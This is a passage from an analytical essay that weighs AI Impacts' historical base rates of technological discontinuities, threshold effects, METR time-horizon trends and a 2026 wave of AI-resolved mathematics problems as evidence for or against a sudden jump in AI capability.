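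Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to revise the one-third assumption, then tested the point about width by splitting the list into 21 broad categories and 29 narrower ones. Big discontinuities appeared in 24 per cent of each group, while medium ones appeared in 29 per cent of the broad categories and 10 per cent of the narrower ones. This is only weak evidence against the point about width, because it rests on 12 big discontinuities and the same person judged both the width of each category and the size of its jump.

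In a later discussion, collected in *All of NunoSempere's Comments + Replies*, Sempere cited the 24 per cent figure again to challenge people who were using 5 per cent. One respondent found 24 per cent "pretty reasonable" as the chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history, but disagreed about individual cases and wanted to know whether there had been a jump in something like the ability to heat a home or travel long distances. By that standard, most of AI Impacts' moderate entries would matter little, because they concern the size of ships and the height of buildings.

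## What the frequencies imply for a sudden jump in AI

The argument from old technologies to AI has three premises: jumps of ten years or more are uncommon, AI resembles the technologies in the sample, and nothing special about AI makes a jump more likely than the base rate. If all three hold, AI will probably not make such a jump as it approaches human-level ability. AI Impacts made a similar argument in 2018, although it called the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

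### How uncommon the jumps are

In 2018 AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, and it called the base rate "extremely low". By 2020 it had found 88, and Grace wrote that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". Part of the increase came from calculating more systematically, which revealed many jumps that nobody would have noticed by eye. Grace was unsure how much those matter.

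Robust jumps are not especially rare over a trend's whole history, since 16 of the 38 trends had at least one, but they are rare in any given year. The average chance of a large robust jump was 0.1 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent over a decade. But AI researchers set records far more often than shipbuilders did, and large robust jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points. At that rate, a field that sets ten records a year would have roughly a three-in-four chance of a large robust jump within a decade (both decade figures calculated here). The higher figure is surely wrong, because a record set a few weeks after the last one is seldom a century of progress ahead of it.

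Grace also found that about 14 per cent of the progress in a trend came in large robust jumps, so a trend had roughly a 14 per cent chance of passing any particular level of performance during one. This is a better starting point for estimating the chance that AI will reach human level in a sudden leap. Even this figure is probably too high, since people suggested many of the trends because they looked abrupt.

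### The AI trends

AI Impacts studied two AI trends, which Grace acknowledges isn't very many, and found no ten-year jump in either. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that, as Grace notes, a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in labelling images, was only a few years ahead of earlier results in the ImageNet contest, and those results covered a very short period.

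Some people cited AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games by one method, as a jump in the ability of a single system to play many games. AI Impacts had not investigated the claim, and asked whether anyone had already been trying to improve that ability. It said it would think a sudden jump in AI more likely if recent AI progress had included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been working on.

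More recent evidence comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), which describes reasonable arguments for expecting very fast AI progress in 2025. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and several ran training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps. This is more informative than it would have been if the resources going into AI had not risen so sharply.

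### Whether bridges are evidence about algorithms

Two or three smooth AI trends cannot support the second premise alone, so it depends mostly on ships, bridges and the other technologies. Rob Bensinger questioned their relevance in a written debate between Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who all study the risks of AI. There may be an undiscovered algorithm, different from current ones, that can reason about science as well as a person without needing much computing power. Bensinger saw no reason why ship sizes or bridge lengths should have been jumpier in a world where such an algorithm exists than in one where it doesn't. Yudkowsky strongly agreed, and compared the method to making a forecast near the dawn of humanity based on how often earlier adaptations had helped other species.

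Carl Shulman replied that the history is evidence about ideas in general. Progress, including in computer science, has mostly come from many modest ideas contributed by thousands or millions of people. Shulman expected AI to accelerate wildly once it helps to improve its own hardware and software. He thought it would be a "separate, additional miracle" if a single algorithm also made AI vastly better at exactly that time.

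Ajeya Cotra defended a narrower connection. In Cotra's view, AI Impacts was asking how often people who put a lot of resources into improving a technology find an innovation that improves it greatly. Comparing AI with bridges then requires only that people are trying hard to improve both.

Cotra's version is easier to defend, but it changes which trends are relevant. As Cotra describes it, Paul Christiano expects smooth progress in things that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in things that almost nobody is trying to improve, such as the height a plane has flown. Most of the moderate class is closer to the second kind, since 41 of its 49 entries concern product features. Only three of AI Impacts' trends took account of costs as well as performance. None of the three had a discontinuity, but they were particularly hard to measure, so the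 researchers could easily have missed one.

Bensinger accepted that a randomly chosen technology would probably have little impact, but thought this matters little once one looks at the specific technology. AI Impacts also treats the base rate as only a starting estimate. They therefore disagree mainly about how strong the evidence specific to AI is, which is the subject of the third premise.

### Thresholds

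AI Impacts considered eleven reasons why AI might be special and found none of them convincing. It often answered that the same reason applies to technologies that did not jump. One reason was that software is easy to copy, so the first human-level AI could soon be running on many machines. But audio player software is just as easy to copy, and a new player normally replaces a slightly worse one that everybody already has. Another was that intelligence might depend on a single simple idea, but people have invented many simple things before.

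Thresholds are harder to dismiss, because they seem to explain at least two of the ten robust large events. Until 1919, ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that with enough range it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Comparing average speeds for both would probably remove even that lead. But planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, because a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners, so those years of gradual improvement appeared in the record as a single jump of 351 years.

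The first intercontinental missile followed a similar pattern in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it starts out at about 7,000 knots, by Grace's rough calculation. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and someone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. A similar jump could happen in AI if systems gradually get better at a job but nobody can use them for it until they reach some minimum level of reliability.

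AI Impacts had discussed a version of this in 2018, under the name "payoff thresholds". Boats that improve gradually may one day be able to reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with an example in which existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun would be a hundred times more useful if its bullets went just over 500 metres per second instead of just under. Manufacturers would be willing to pay nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. Bullet speed might then jump, but the price would jump too, and buyers would get little more for their money. Nuclear weapons fit this account because they were a huge leap in explosive power by weight, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar.

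This answer is about value for money, so performance could still jump. A very expensive AI system that suddenly performed far better could matter a great deal, as nuclear weapons did. The answer also holds only if people anticipate the threshold and invest accordingly. AI Impacts presents it as a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

Human ability could be a threshold, because an AI system slightly better than its human competitors might be worth far more than one slightly worse. AI Impacts replied that people vary widely in skill, and that machines will overtake them at different times in different tasks.

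### Ten years is a long time in AI

In 2020 Nuño Sempere, who had estimated that about 10 per cent of technologies have a large robust jump, raised the figure to 30 per cent for AI. If AI is one of the technologies that jump, Sempere put the chance at perhaps 2 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.6 per cent a year (calculated here), about six times Sempere's figure for technologies in general. Sempere admitted that the adjustment was not principled and drew on past forecasting experience. The estimate leaves out moderate jumps.

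One possible reason for the increase was that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, might have been a discontinuity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed because GPT-3 had continued a known relationship between the resources put into a model and its performance. A jump in performance would therefore require a jump in spending. Shah imagined that the United States had secretly been running an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It might cost about $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the biggest AI projects. But the computing power behind leading AI systems had been growing so quickly that Shah equated this 10,000-fold increase with slightly under four years of progress, less than the 10 years needed for a moderate discontinuity.

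Recent measurements make the problem clearer. The research organisation METR tracks how long a task AI can handle. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that pace:

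ten years of progress = 120 months ÷ 3.6 ≈ 33 doublings ≈ a ten-billion-fold increase

To count as a moderate discontinuity, a new model would have to jump from 27-hour tasks to tasks that would take one person more than 100 million years of full-time work (calculated here).

If the earlier rate of progress was slower, a smaller jump would qualify as a moderate discontinuity, but the difference is too small to matter. ryan_greenblatt gives a doubling time of about 210 days for the long-run trend and about 135 days for 2025. The last column of the table shows how much progress it would take to go from 27-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, which is about a working year. All the results are this report's own calculations.

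| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Progress from 27 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run trend, as of 2025) | about 170,000-fold | 3.6 years |
| 135 days (2025) | about 140-million-fold | 2.3 years |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | about ten-billion-fold | 1.9 years |

An overnight jump from models that can do several days' work to one that can do a year's work would not be a discontinuity at any of these rates, though it would astonish most people. A lasting acceleration would also be slow to put horizons ten years ahead of the old trend. If the doubling time fell from 210 days to 3.6 months and stayed there, gaining that lead would take almost eleven years (calculated here).

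Even jumps far below the threshold can make forecasts wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives an example. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve hours, and by March the prediction looked much too conservative. Yet the new model was only about six months ahead of the 210-day trend. Cotra warns that the estimate of its horizon is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would have put it less than two years ahead (both leads are calculated here).

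Errors in the data are unlikely to change this conclusion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A 10 per cent change in either direction would put the ten-year requirement between about a billion-fold and about a hundred-billion-fold (calculated here). The pace may also change. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year, but a doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year.

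A more basic problem is that one doubling may not be worth the same as another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model could gain several doublings in the easy range without having improved much. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, and that without such a measure nobody can tell how large an improvement a new model was. Converting progress into years doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to choose the scale on which past progress looks steady.

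The absence of a moderate discontinuity in AI is not very reassuring, because a much smaller jump could matter, and so could fast growth with no jump at all. AI Impacts similarly argues that when AI improves itself, each step might be only a little faster than the last, but that if growth became fast enough soon enough, it would feel to people much like a discontinuity.

### Open problems in mathematics

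When a trend is slow, a modest number of results can be worth decades of progress. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months of 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

By AI Impacts' method, the previous rate was therefore fewer than 32 problems in 34 years. At that rate, the new results are worth more than 34 years of progress, or a jump of at least 33 years after subtracting the six months that passed. At the record pace of four a year, the same 32 problems are worth 8 years, or a jump of 7.5 (both calculated here). The wave is a moderate discontinuity by the first calculation and no discontinuity by the second. The first fits AI Impacts' rules better, since they use an average rate rather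 than the best year. The wave would probably also count as robust, because it produced eight times as many results in six months as the best earlier year did.

Both calculations treat six months of results as a single jump. If the problems are counted one at a time, each is worth perhaps a year or two of progress, and none is a discontinuity. The land speed record has no discontinuities for much the same reason.

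There is a good case for grouping at least some of the results into a single jump. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and one model had produced nearly all of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved, and that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing. AI Impacts attributes a jump to the ship or discovery behind it, which here would be the model. If the release resolved ten of djbinder's 100 problems, it would be a ten-year jump by itself (calculated here). The paper also reports that the release covered 90 of a "top 500", but that list ranks problems by AI systems' judgement, so the number can't be applied to djbinder's list.

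The whole wave is harder to call a single event, because Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous problem in mathematics, six weeks later using models from a different company, Anthropic. The wave seems more like a change of pace than a single leap. djbinder's list cannot show for long whether the new pace will last, because at that pace the remaining 68 problems would be solved in about a year.

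The wave also looks like another case of a threshold. djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In 2025 the best ones matched the world's top high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. None of that progress resolved a famous open problem. Once the models were good enough to do so, years of fast improvement showed up within months in the much slower trend of resolving such problems, much as planes suddenly took over the Atlantic record. Measuring only the models' rate of improvement might have shown no discontinuity.

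Mathematics also comes close to meeting the test that AI Impacts set when it discussed AlphaZero. People had been working on these problems, some for more than a century. Whether the wave of results also counts as a substantial discontinuity depends on which earlier rate of progress one compares it with and how many of the results one treats as a single event.
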